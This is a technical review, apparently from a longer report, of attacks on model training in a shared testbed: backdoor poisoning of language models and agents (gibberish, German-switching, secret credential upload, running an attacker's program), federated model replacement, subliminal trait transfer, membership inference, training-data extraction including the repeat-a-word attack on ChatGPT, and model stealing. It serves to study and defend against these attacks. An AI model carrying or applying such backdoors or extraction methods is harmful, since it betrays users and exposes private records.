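To separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage of the training data, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

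The backdoor was meant to make a model write normally until it met a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, the trigger and a string of random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability of token t given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

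The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size and amount of clean data tested. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The runs with 500 documents gave the same result, and in those runs models of every size learned the backdoor at about the same point in training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.007% of the smallest dataset, which had 6 billion tokens, and 0.00016% of the largest. The attack worked about equally well in both, although the poisoned share was 43 times smaller in the largest.

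A likely reason is that clean text contains no evidence against the backdoor. In the rare-drug example, the attacker's 500 notes had to outweigh 200 genuine notes about the same drug. A made-up trigger does not appear in clean text, so another billion tokens of it would add no counterexamples. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution.

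The share still matters if the attacker just wants a worse model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared clean models with models whose training text they had partly corrupted, and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ followed an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share. The constants C and a varied with model size and training time. If the training loss changes smoothly with ε near the best clean solution, a should be 2, because small movements away from an optimum have no first-order effect. Halving the poisoned share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. In either case, more clean data protects a testbed against general vandalism much better than against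 a backdoor.

### Timing and concentration of the poison

Training 72 models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other variables on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers published intermediate versions, so other researchers can restart training partway through. In these tests, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. This is a more specific change than producing gibberish, because the model has to continue the text sensibly in German.

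The number of poisoned examples again predicted success when their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. An attacker needed slightly more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell into the same batch, a group of examples that together produce one change to the model's weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data for the attack to succeed, but they did not test this directly.

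They also added fully poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training batches. With the learning rate (the size of each training step) held constant, four such batches were enough for the attack to succeed at every point. That is about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, although the behaviour and the measure of success also differed. An attacker who reaches the data late in training therefore has no obvious disadvantage.

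The backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks. At first it reacted to some phrases that only resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data soon corrected this. A tester trying similar phrases would therefore have been most likely to notice the backdoor right after the poisoning. Clean training also weakened the backdoor, but slowly and at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

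### Fine-tuning on poisoned data

Most groups in a testbed fine-tune existing models, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to their situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the model would learn to comply only when the trigger was present. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

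Souly and colleagues repeated the German-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune over the internet. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At the largest size, 90 examples are 0.09% of the data. In a formula fitted to the results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely rises as the dataset grows, though the researchers caution that other formulas could fit as well.

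The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the dataset, and those placed at the beginning lost nearly all their effect once the model had trained on enough clean examples. An outside supplier normally controls neither the settings nor the order of the data, so the same poisoned file may succeed in one group's project and fail in another's.

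Later fine-tuning experiments mostly support the finding that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, but the number needed differs between experiments. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which one contributor, in a position like that of a testbed member, plants examples that help extract the other contributors' data from the finished model. The attack worked similarly well with 100 poisoned examples as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000.

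In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into an agent, a model that can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent secretly upload the user's credentials when the system date showed a certain year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It was never installed with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the dataset, but installation became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether the number of poisoned examples needed is independent of dataset size than the hundredfold range that Souly and colleagues used.

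Clean examples did keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 models that learned it from at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Chance also affected the results near the threshold. Four runs with the same numbers of examples and almost the same training loss had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so an operator cannot tell from the training loss whether an attack has worked.

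Experiments that choose poisoned examples at random can underestimate how strong an attack could be. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples carried the poison. Across three attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, success ranged from 3% to 80%. The examples that work best individually do not necessarily make the best set, because some duplicate each other's effect and others work well only in combination. Testing every set is impossible, since there are about 10²¹ ways to choose just 9 examples from 900.

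Muhamed and colleagues instead trained a second model on the results of a few hundred fine-tuning runs to predict which sets would work, then tested only the most promising ones. The predictor also worked when they trained it on small runs and used it to choose poison for a larger one. Operators therefore cannot safely treat thresholds from experiments with random poison as minimums. A contributing member of a testbed may well have enough computing time for such a search.

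### More complex behaviour and later training

Souly and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. They left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that success with 250 documents on models of up to 13 billion parameters does not prove that the same number could teach a much larger model to steal data.

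Souly and colleagues also did not put their poisoned models through realistic safety training. They tried a simplified version on the German-switching models, training them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, the training removed the backdoor almost completely. This was an easy test for the defender because the training directly opposed the hidden behaviour, and a real operator would not know which behaviour to oppose.

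Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour and a fuller training process. (They say the backdoors of Souly and colleagues survived later training, but the simplified test gave the opposite result.) They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that works through a command line. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without changing the model.

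One version of the attack used a string of unusual characters as its trigger, and the other used a company's name in a file path, which might occur in an honest user's request. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted a success if it ran the attacker's command at least once. For the largest model, success averaged 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the unusual characters. On a single attempt, the figures were 50.9% and 1.8%. The file-path attack was much weaker in smaller models, at 51.9% and 13.1% over 32 attempts, and repeated runs of the middle-sized model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so these results are evidence about model size and do not show whether a larger dataset would dilute the poison.

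The 92.7% result came from documents that stated in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change, that the trigger calls for the command. Documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the later training overwrites a pattern of replies more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. This is a problem for a testbed because a reviewer would probably notice a suspicious conversation sooner than a dull technical note.

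To see how little poison was enough, the researchers lowered the amount for the largest model and the unusual characters, using single runs. Success over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at the full rate to 0.8% at a tenth of that rate and 1.4% at a two-hundredth. The slight rise is probably noise. The smallest amount was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish.

| Hidden behaviour | Stage of poisoning | Poisoned examples and result |
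|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 failed; 250 worked at every model size |
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 gave over 80% success |
| Uploading credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | No run below about 750 reached 90%; common from about 1,000 |
| Running an attacker's program, unusual characters as trigger (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, followed by clean training | 2,500 gave 1.4% over 32 attempts; about 500,000 gave 20.0% |

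The models, triggers and measures of success all differ, so the table cannot show how many poisoned samples a given attack would need. It does suggest that the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour and not to attacks in general. In the example testbed, the website owner with 500 notes would have enough for the first two attacks but not the third. A member with 50,000 notes would have far more than any of the three requires.

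### Scaled updates in federated learning

Blanchard and colleagues proved that in federated learning, one participant who knows all the other updates can control the average. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2018) showed that a dishonest group can plant a backdoor without knowing the other updates by enlarging its own, a method the paper calls model replacement.

*Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Let V be the current shared weights, Vᵢ the weights that participant i proposes, n the number of participants and η the server's learning rate. The server computes

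V_new = V + (η/n) Σ (Vᵢ − V).

An attacker who wants the weights V\*, which contain a backdoor, multiplies the desired change by n/η and sends V + (n/η)(V\* − V). The server's averaging cancels the multiplication, so the new shared model is V\* plus η/n times the sum of the honest changes.

Suppose there are 20 groups, η is 1, and the attacker wants to change a weight from 3 to 2. The attacker sends 3 − 20 = −17. If the 19 honest groups each propose to raise the weight by 0.01, the result is 2.0095, very close to the target. If they each propose to raise it by 1, as they might early in training, the result is 2.95. The method therefore works best near the end of training, when honest groups propose only small changes.

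*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) accepts that model replacement can be highly effective but considers it less realistic in practical systems than a slower attack, in which a malicious participant sends ordinary-looking backdoored updates over many rounds. This objection is weaker in a testbed where the same 20 groups take part in every round, since any of them can wait for the right moment. However, a change 20 times the usual size is conspicuous, and rules such as Krum are designed to reject outliers.

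Recent tests suggest that it is often hard to exclude attackers without also excluding honest participants. *FedSurrogate* (2026) compares several filters on image-classification tasks. In one comparison, FLAME flagged every malicious participant but also 31.9% of the honest ones, and Snowball flagged 87.6% of the honest ones. With 16 honest groups out of 20, FLAME would exclude about five honest groups and Snowball about fourteen. FLShield wrongly flagged only 1.8% of honest participants but caught just 22.8% of attackers. An older filter, FoolsGold, did well on both measures, catching 99.5% of attackers and wrongly flagging 7.7% of honest participants.

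The paper's own defence kept the backdoor's success below 2.5% with 20 to 100 participants, a fifth of them malicious. The model's accuracy was 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points lower than in federated training without an attack. These results are encouraging for image classifiers, but they do not cover a language model trained by hospitals with very different patients.

### Traits that pass through model-generated data

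Groups in a testbed may also share text that a model has written. For example, a group that cannot release its real clinical notes might generate artificial ones to share. Even if reviewers read every note and found nothing wrong, a model trained on the notes might still pick up a trait of the model that wrote them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it in their paper *Subliminal Learning*.

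In the basic experiment, a teacher model with some trait generates data on an unrelated subject, and a student model trains on that data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version in which researchers instruct the teacher to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. After training on these numbers, which never mention cats, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and even starts making cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with harmful tendencies, and with code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

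Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights closer to the teacher. The outputs apparently contain slight statistical patterns that affect only a model with matching weights. A human reader or a filter that searches for forbidden subjects would not detect these patterns.

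Testbeds may often meet this condition because their groups tend to download the same few pretrained models. In the example, if one group's model has a backdoor or a bias and generates notes for the other nineteen groups, those using the same base model could be at risk even if the notes look perfect. It is harder to say whether a backdoor with a specific trigger would spread this way than whether a general preference would. A provenance record that names the generating model and its base model would at least let a group choose data generated by a model from a different family.

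Researchers disagree about the cause. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another team later reported it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation on the GPT models. If it is correct, groups that retrain all the weights are at less risk, but many academic groups use LoRA because they cannot afford full retraining.

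### Feasibility and frequency

For poisoning to do harm, someone has to attempt it, the poisoned material has to get into a training set, and training has to produce the behaviour the attacker intended. In laboratory experiments, the researchers put the material into the dataset themselves, so their success rates measure only the last step. Souly and colleagues tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents equally often and successfully poisoned 48 of their 72 models. This two-thirds success rate depends on the amounts they chose to test, and would have been 100% without the 100-document runs.

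The experiments are good evidence that such attacks are feasible. They cannot show how many attackers exist or how many real models contain a backdoor, because the tested models were not a random sample of those in use.

Some researchers have begun to study how poisoned text gets into training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a method for tracing text planted on web pages through crawling, extraction and quality filtering. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such text can get through realistic pipelines. Filters probably catch a poisoned page that ends in hundreds of random tokens more easily than one that reads like a well-written technical note.

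Opponents of AI already use tools that feed poisoned text and code to web crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studies these tools, including Poison Fountain, which appeared in December 2025. Online discussions are divided on whether the tools' output survives filtering, with 11 claiming that it does and 16 expecting filters to remove it. According to the paper, nobody had previously measured what happens to this output, so it traces the output into Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies several major training datasets. Such measurements can eventually give a rate of poisoning for the open web, but that rate would not include poisoning by members of a testbed, because their files do not pass through a public crawl.

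## Experiments that extract training data and copy models

Unlike poisoners, who have to change what goes into a model, some attackers only need to study its answers. Their attacks work because training lowers a model's error more on its training examples than on new ones. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, attacked three image classifiers that labelled all their training images correctly but only 60% to 90% of new images. This gap comes partly from memorising individual examples, and some theoretical work suggests that a model may need some memorisation to reach its best accuracy.

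### Membership inference with reference models

The simplest membership inference attack computes the model's error on a record and labels the record a member of the training set if the error is low. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a classifier trained on 25,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the labels were right about 60% of the time, but among the 1% of photographs with the lowest error, only 48% were members. A record may have a low error just because it is easy to classify. In the example testbed, a model will probably classify a standard note about a mild cold correctly whether or not it trained on that note.

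The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for how difficult each record is. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without it. Each reference model gives the record's correct label some probability p, which the attacker converts to

φ = log(p / (1 − p)).

This conversion makes the values roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean and a variance are enough to describe each group. The attacker then queries the target model, computes its φ for the record, and calculates

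Λ = (likelihood of φ under the "with" curve) / (likelihood of φ under the "without" curve).

Suppose that models trained with a certain note average φ = 5 and models trained without it average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the correct label a probability of 99.6%, φ is 5.5 and Λ is e³, which means the result is about 20 times as likely if the note was in the training data. The attacker guesses that the note was in the training data when Λ exceeds a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but misses more notes that were in the training data.

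Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for most datasets. One CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training all 256 took about 26 hours of computing. In a version of the attack that needs less computing, the attacker trains only models without the targeted record, and can do so before choosing which records to target. This version identified at most 20% fewer members of the training set.

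Average accuracy is a poor measure of such attacks. One attack might identify 0.1% of people with certainty and guess at random about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously harms anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of members an attack correctly identifies (the true-positive rate) when it mislabels very few non-members as members (a low false-positive rate).

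The false-positive rate matters especially when few candidates are members. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have notes in the training data. An attack with a 10% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 100 members and 99 non-members, so a flagged patient has about a 50% chance of being a member. An attack with a 60% true-positive rate and a 40% false-positive rate is right more often on a list that is half members. On this list, however, it flags 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so a flagged patient has only a 1.5% chance of being a member.

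At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA identified 8.4% of training-set members on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 1.4% for a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. The simple error test identified almost none in any of the three cases.

To run this attack in a testbed, an attacker only needs to query the model, see its probabilities, and have similar data for the reference models. Contributing members have such data. They gain little from the attack if they can already read the common dataset, but more if an enclave or federated learning hides the records. An outsider can run it on a released model if they can find similar notes elsewhere.

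An operator can roughly estimate the risk without training reference models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's average test error to its average training error. A high ratio is a warning sign, but because it is calculated from averages, it cannot show which patients are exposed.

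### The dispute over large language models

Language models seemed to resist membership inference attacks. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took members and non-members from the training and test portions of the same public text collection, the Pile. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 means guessing. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any of the seven sources they tested, except computer code. The best result on the Pile as a whole was 0.558.

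"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" gives two likely reasons why attacks that try to tell whether a document was in the training data often fail. Pretraining uses a very large amount of text and usually shows the model each document about once, so the model has little opportunity to memorise it. Membership is also hard to define for text, because documents share so many phrases. In the average paper from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, that was not in the training data, 41% of seven-word sequences still appeared somewhere in that data.

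This ambiguity can also hide leaks. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in training documents, the attacks confidently classified the altered versions as non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase may keep the sensitive information without matching the original text. A membership test could therefore classify a reworded clinical note as a non-member even though the note still reveals the diagnosis.

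Some earlier papers reported much better results, but many of them used older documents as members and newer ones as non-members. An attack can separate those groups by date or subject without detecting any trace of training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods with no access to the model can beat published attacks on such tests.

Duan and colleagues had not trained their own reference models, so a stronger attack might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and attacked them with LiRA, using 128 reference models per attack. In the most realistic tests, each model was trained for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter. The AUC was 0.699 for the model with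 85 million parameters, 0.547 for the one with 489 million and 0.553 for the largest. The attack clearly worked better than guessing on several models, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in these tests, and vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack more effective. Over ten passes, the attack's AUC against a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Most of the reassuring results come from pretraining with a single pass, so they may not hold for groups that fine-tune on a small dataset several times over. For many records, however, the attack's verdict could switch between "member" and "non-member" depending on the random seed that set the order of the data and on the model under attack.

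In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually well-controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), only the second and third OLMo generations give outsiders complete access to all three stages of training. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's official training, but inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, using a coin flip to choose which one. The institute's own model was trained on the same data except for the replaced passages, so it served as an almost perfect reference, which no real attacker would have.

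Even so, the attack identified few individual documents. For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but the attack caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The result improved with a score adjusted for how predictable each token was and a separate cut-off for each source of documents. The last column of the table repeats the calculation from the patient example.

| Score | Cut-off | Members caught at 1% false positives | Chance that a flagged document is a member, if 1% of candidates are |
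|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison with the reference | One for all sources | 3.8% | 4% |
| Simple comparison with the reference | One per source | 16.5% | 14% |
| Adjusted for predictability | One for all sources | 8.8% | 8% |
| Adjusted for predictability | One per source | 31.4% | 24% |

These figures may be somewhat high for ordinary training, because each inserted document started at the beginning of a text window, which makes detection easier. Repetition had a much larger effect than better scoring. The attack identified most of the research papers in the training data once each had appeared in training somewhere between four and eight times. A patient whose standard history appears in many notes may therefore be much easier to detect than one who appears once.

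A whole collection is also much easier to detect than a single document. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the attacks work on language models only when the attacker combines evidence from several documents. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to detect the use of a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. They needed 14 with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published model from before this training stage. Groups in a testbed usually have the equivalent of that earlier model, because they downloaded the base model before fine-tuning it. One group could therefore find out whether another had trained on a certain hospital's notes, or whether somebody had used its own notes without permission.

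Checking whether particular documents were in a model's training data requires comparable documents that certainly were not. In the OLMo experiment, the new model also assigned higher probability to research papers that nobody had inserted, apparently because it had trained on similar papers. This increase was larger than the additional effect of inserting a paper. A group that only compared two models might wrongly conclude that its notes were in the training set when the model had only seen other notes from the same hospital.

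Duan and colleagues were right that an attacker could learn very little about individual documents from the attacks then available. The later experiments show that training does leave a measurable trace, and that the earlier attacks failed partly because they were weak. A document used once in pretraining is still hard to identify with confidence.

### Recovering text from language models

Training-data extraction recovers text that a model was trained on, usually after the attacker supplies the opening words, whereas membership inference can only confirm a guess that a record the attacker already has was used in training.

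An attacker can infer that a model trained on a record even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA, a membership inference attack, rated most likely to be in the training data. Of these, 713 were. They then estimated how easily an attacker could make the model reproduce the records. For the easiest training record, an attacker would need over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

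The best-known extraction attack targeted ChatGPT. ChatGPT's training as an assistant normally keeps it from continuing arbitrary text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers got around this by asking it to repeat one word forever. After several hundred repetitions, it usually began producing other text, a small fraction of which was copied from the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that this attack produced training data 150 times more often than normal use did, and that related attacks could extract gigabytes of text from open models such as Pythia.

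Later training as an assistant is evidently better at hiding memorised text than at removing it. Similarly, when Banaei and colleagues put their OLMo model through its full official assistant training, the inserted documents kept 89% of their extra likelihood on average.

Tests for such leaks can easily underestimate them. A common test gives the model part of a text, always picks the most likely next token, and checks whether the output matches the original. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, this test recovered 7.24% of the passages tried. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the figure rose to 20.91% with a method that also considers less likely outputs. An attacker who can query the model many times can get those outputs too.

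Commercial models released in 2025 still reproduced long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the longest nearly exact passage extracted from the first Harry Potter book was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1. The low figure for GPT-4.1 may reflect better blocking rather than less memorisation. All four companies have since released newer models, which these results do not cover.

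A famous novel probably appears in web data many times, whereas most clinical notes should appear once, so the book results are a poor estimate of the risk to a typical note. They are more relevant to standard text that a hospital pastes into thousands of records, or to a note that several groups contributed separately. Removing duplicates should reduce this risk, and Duan and colleagues found that it also made membership inference less effective. Extraction requires only query access, so any user of a released model could try it. An attacker with a copy of the weights could also calculate the probability of any text directly and would leave no query log.

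### Copying a model through queries

Attackers can also recover some of a model's weights from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries, up to mathematical changes that don't affect the model's output. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they found the layer's exact width and estimated that recovering its weights would cost under $2,000.

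Such an attack is possible because a language model's last step multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 1,024 numbers, the scores for tens of thousands of tokens can vary in only 1,024 independent directions. With enough sets of scores, an attacker can count these directions to find the layer's width, and then work out the matrix.

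One layer is not enough to run the model. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, note that methods for exactly recovering all the weights work only on small models and typically need very precise numerical answers. OpenAI has released several generations of models since these experiments, so the prices are mainly of historical interest. In a testbed, an interface that returns detailed scores discloses more than one that returns only "urgent" or "routine". Even if the interface returns only labels, an attacker can collect many answers and train a new model to imitate them.

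Anyone with access to the interface, including another group in the testbed, can try to copy a model by querying it. Another group might also attack the shared hardware. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, links model extraction to Rowhammer, a technique that exploits electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells.

### Poisoned records that expose other people's records

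The attacks described so far do not alter the training data. An attacker who can also add records to it can make other people's records much easier to detect. *Truth Serum* demonstrates this for membership inference and for extracting secrets.

The attacker adds copies of the target record with the wrong label, so that the victim's correctly labelled record contradicts them and has an unusually large influence on the model. Adding correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would then memorise the record whether or not the victim's copy was there.

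The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that gives each note the majority label of its five most similar training notes. Suppose the target note's true label is "urgent". The attacker adds four exact copies, two labelled "urgent" and two "routine", and a slightly altered copy labelled "routine". If the target note is in the dataset, the five most similar notes are the original and its four exact copies, and the majority label is "urgent". Otherwise, the altered copy is the fifth most similar note, and the majority label is "routine". One query therefore reveals with certainty whether the target note is in the dataset, provided no other training note is as similar to it as the altered copy.

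The attack also worked well on neural networks, although they are less predictable. In tests on CIFAR-10, adding eight mislabelled copies of a target image (0.03% of the training data) raised LiRA's true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. In the patient example, with 1% of candidates as members, this would raise the chance that a flagged person is a member from 41% to 86%.

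Poisoning reduced protection most for ordinary records. For the 5% of images that were hardest to detect without poisoning, adding four mislabelled copies of each raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also made reference models almost unnecessary. With 16 copies per target, a single cut-off for all images identified 43% of members at the same low false-positive rate, so the attack is practical for someone without the computing power to train a hundred models.

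A contributing member or the website owner who controls 500 records could easily supply eight. Either would need to query the finished model and know the target note, or something close to it. The attack still worked reasonably well when the researchers used a similar image instead of the exact one. The researchers did not try to hide the poison. A testbed's normal deduplication would probably catch eight identical notes with the wrong label, but it might miss reworded copies.

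A contributor that supplies a larger share of the data can expose all of the other contributors' records at once. In an experiment with two parties that each supplied half of the data, the attacker gave all of its own images the same label. It could then identify half of the other party's training images while wrongly flagging only 3% of images that were not in the training set, down from 24% without the mislabeling. This is a realistic concern when two hospitals train a model together, but much less so when one group supplies 5% of a dataset. Cryptographic protocols that let parties train jointly without seeing each other's data do not prevent the attack, because the attacker follows the protocol and only chooses bad inputs.

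In the language model experiments, the researchers hid random six-digit numbers in Wikipedia text and tried to recover them from small GPT-2 models trained on it. In the strongest version, the attacker chose the text that came before a secret number and inserted that text 64 times with a false continuation. This reduced the median number of guesses needed to find the secret from 9,018 to 230, out of a million possible numbers. In a testbed, someone who designs the form where hospitals enter patient numbers would be well placed to do this. An attacker who didn't control the form but knew its usual wording could still add false continuations, though this helped less in the experiments. The crowdsourced fine-tuning attack described earlier similarly combines poisoning and extraction.

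Differential privacy limits these attacks too. A less demanding defence, which caps the error any one record can contribute during training, greatly weakened the attack on single images but had no effect on the attack in which one party supplied half of the data.

### Pretrained models that store fine-tuning data

Feng and Tramèr showed that the attacker can also be the supplier of a pretrained model. They altered a model's weights so that it stored some of the records a victim later used to fine-tune it. They call the altered parts data traps.

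A trap is a single unit in the network that computes

h = max(0, w·x + b),

where x is the input and w and b are weights. The attacker sets b so that h is zero for almost every record. When a rare record x̂ does activate the unit, training changes w by −ηg·x̂ and b by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g measures how the error depends on h. The attacker knows the original weights, so they can later divide the change in w by the change in b and obtain x̂. For example, if x̂ is (0.2, 0.8) and ηg is 0.3, the weights change by −0.06 and −0.24 and b changes by −0.3. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.8.

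Fine-tuning continues for thousands of steps, and later records would corrupt the stored one if they activated the same unit. To prevent this, the attacker connects the unit to a very large weight, which makes the model give an essentially random answer for the captured record. If the answer is wrong, the resulting training update pushes the unit's output so low that no later record can activate it. With C possible labels, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C.

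Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable images from a vision model and almost exact copies of questions from BERT, a language model that they had fine-tuned to sort questions into 50 categories. They reconstructed dozens of training examples across their experiments. The tampering lowered the models' accuracy, and traps that failed to close could ruin the fine-tuning. The reported results come from runs in which this did not happen.

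The attack would work much better against testbed projects whose models have many labels. Feng and Tramèr usually kept the number of traps below the number of labels, so that every trap was likely to close. A model that sorts notes into only "urgent" and "routine" would have room for one trap, with a 50% chance of failure, while one that assigns notes to 50 diagnoses would have room for many more. Feng and Tramèr also assumed that the victim retrains all the weights, and they did not test LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power.

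An outside supplier can plant the traps by publishing a model, but must then wait for someone to release a fine-tuned version. A contributing member has an easier route because the testbed's registry lets the same person upload the original and download the fine-tuned versions. Query access alone may be enough to extract data from a small network. Feng and Tramèr reconstructed a training image from one with fewer than 10,000 queries.

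A simpler backdoor allows perfect membership inference through queries. The attacker sets up one unit to respond only to a chosen record, then checks whether the model's output for that record changed after fine-tuning. With this method, Feng and Tramèr came close to the maximum leakage that differential privacy allows. Groups sometimes accept a loose privacy limit, such as ε above 8, because ordinary attacks leak much less than the theoretical maximum. This is unsafe for groups that don't trust the supplier of their pretrained model.

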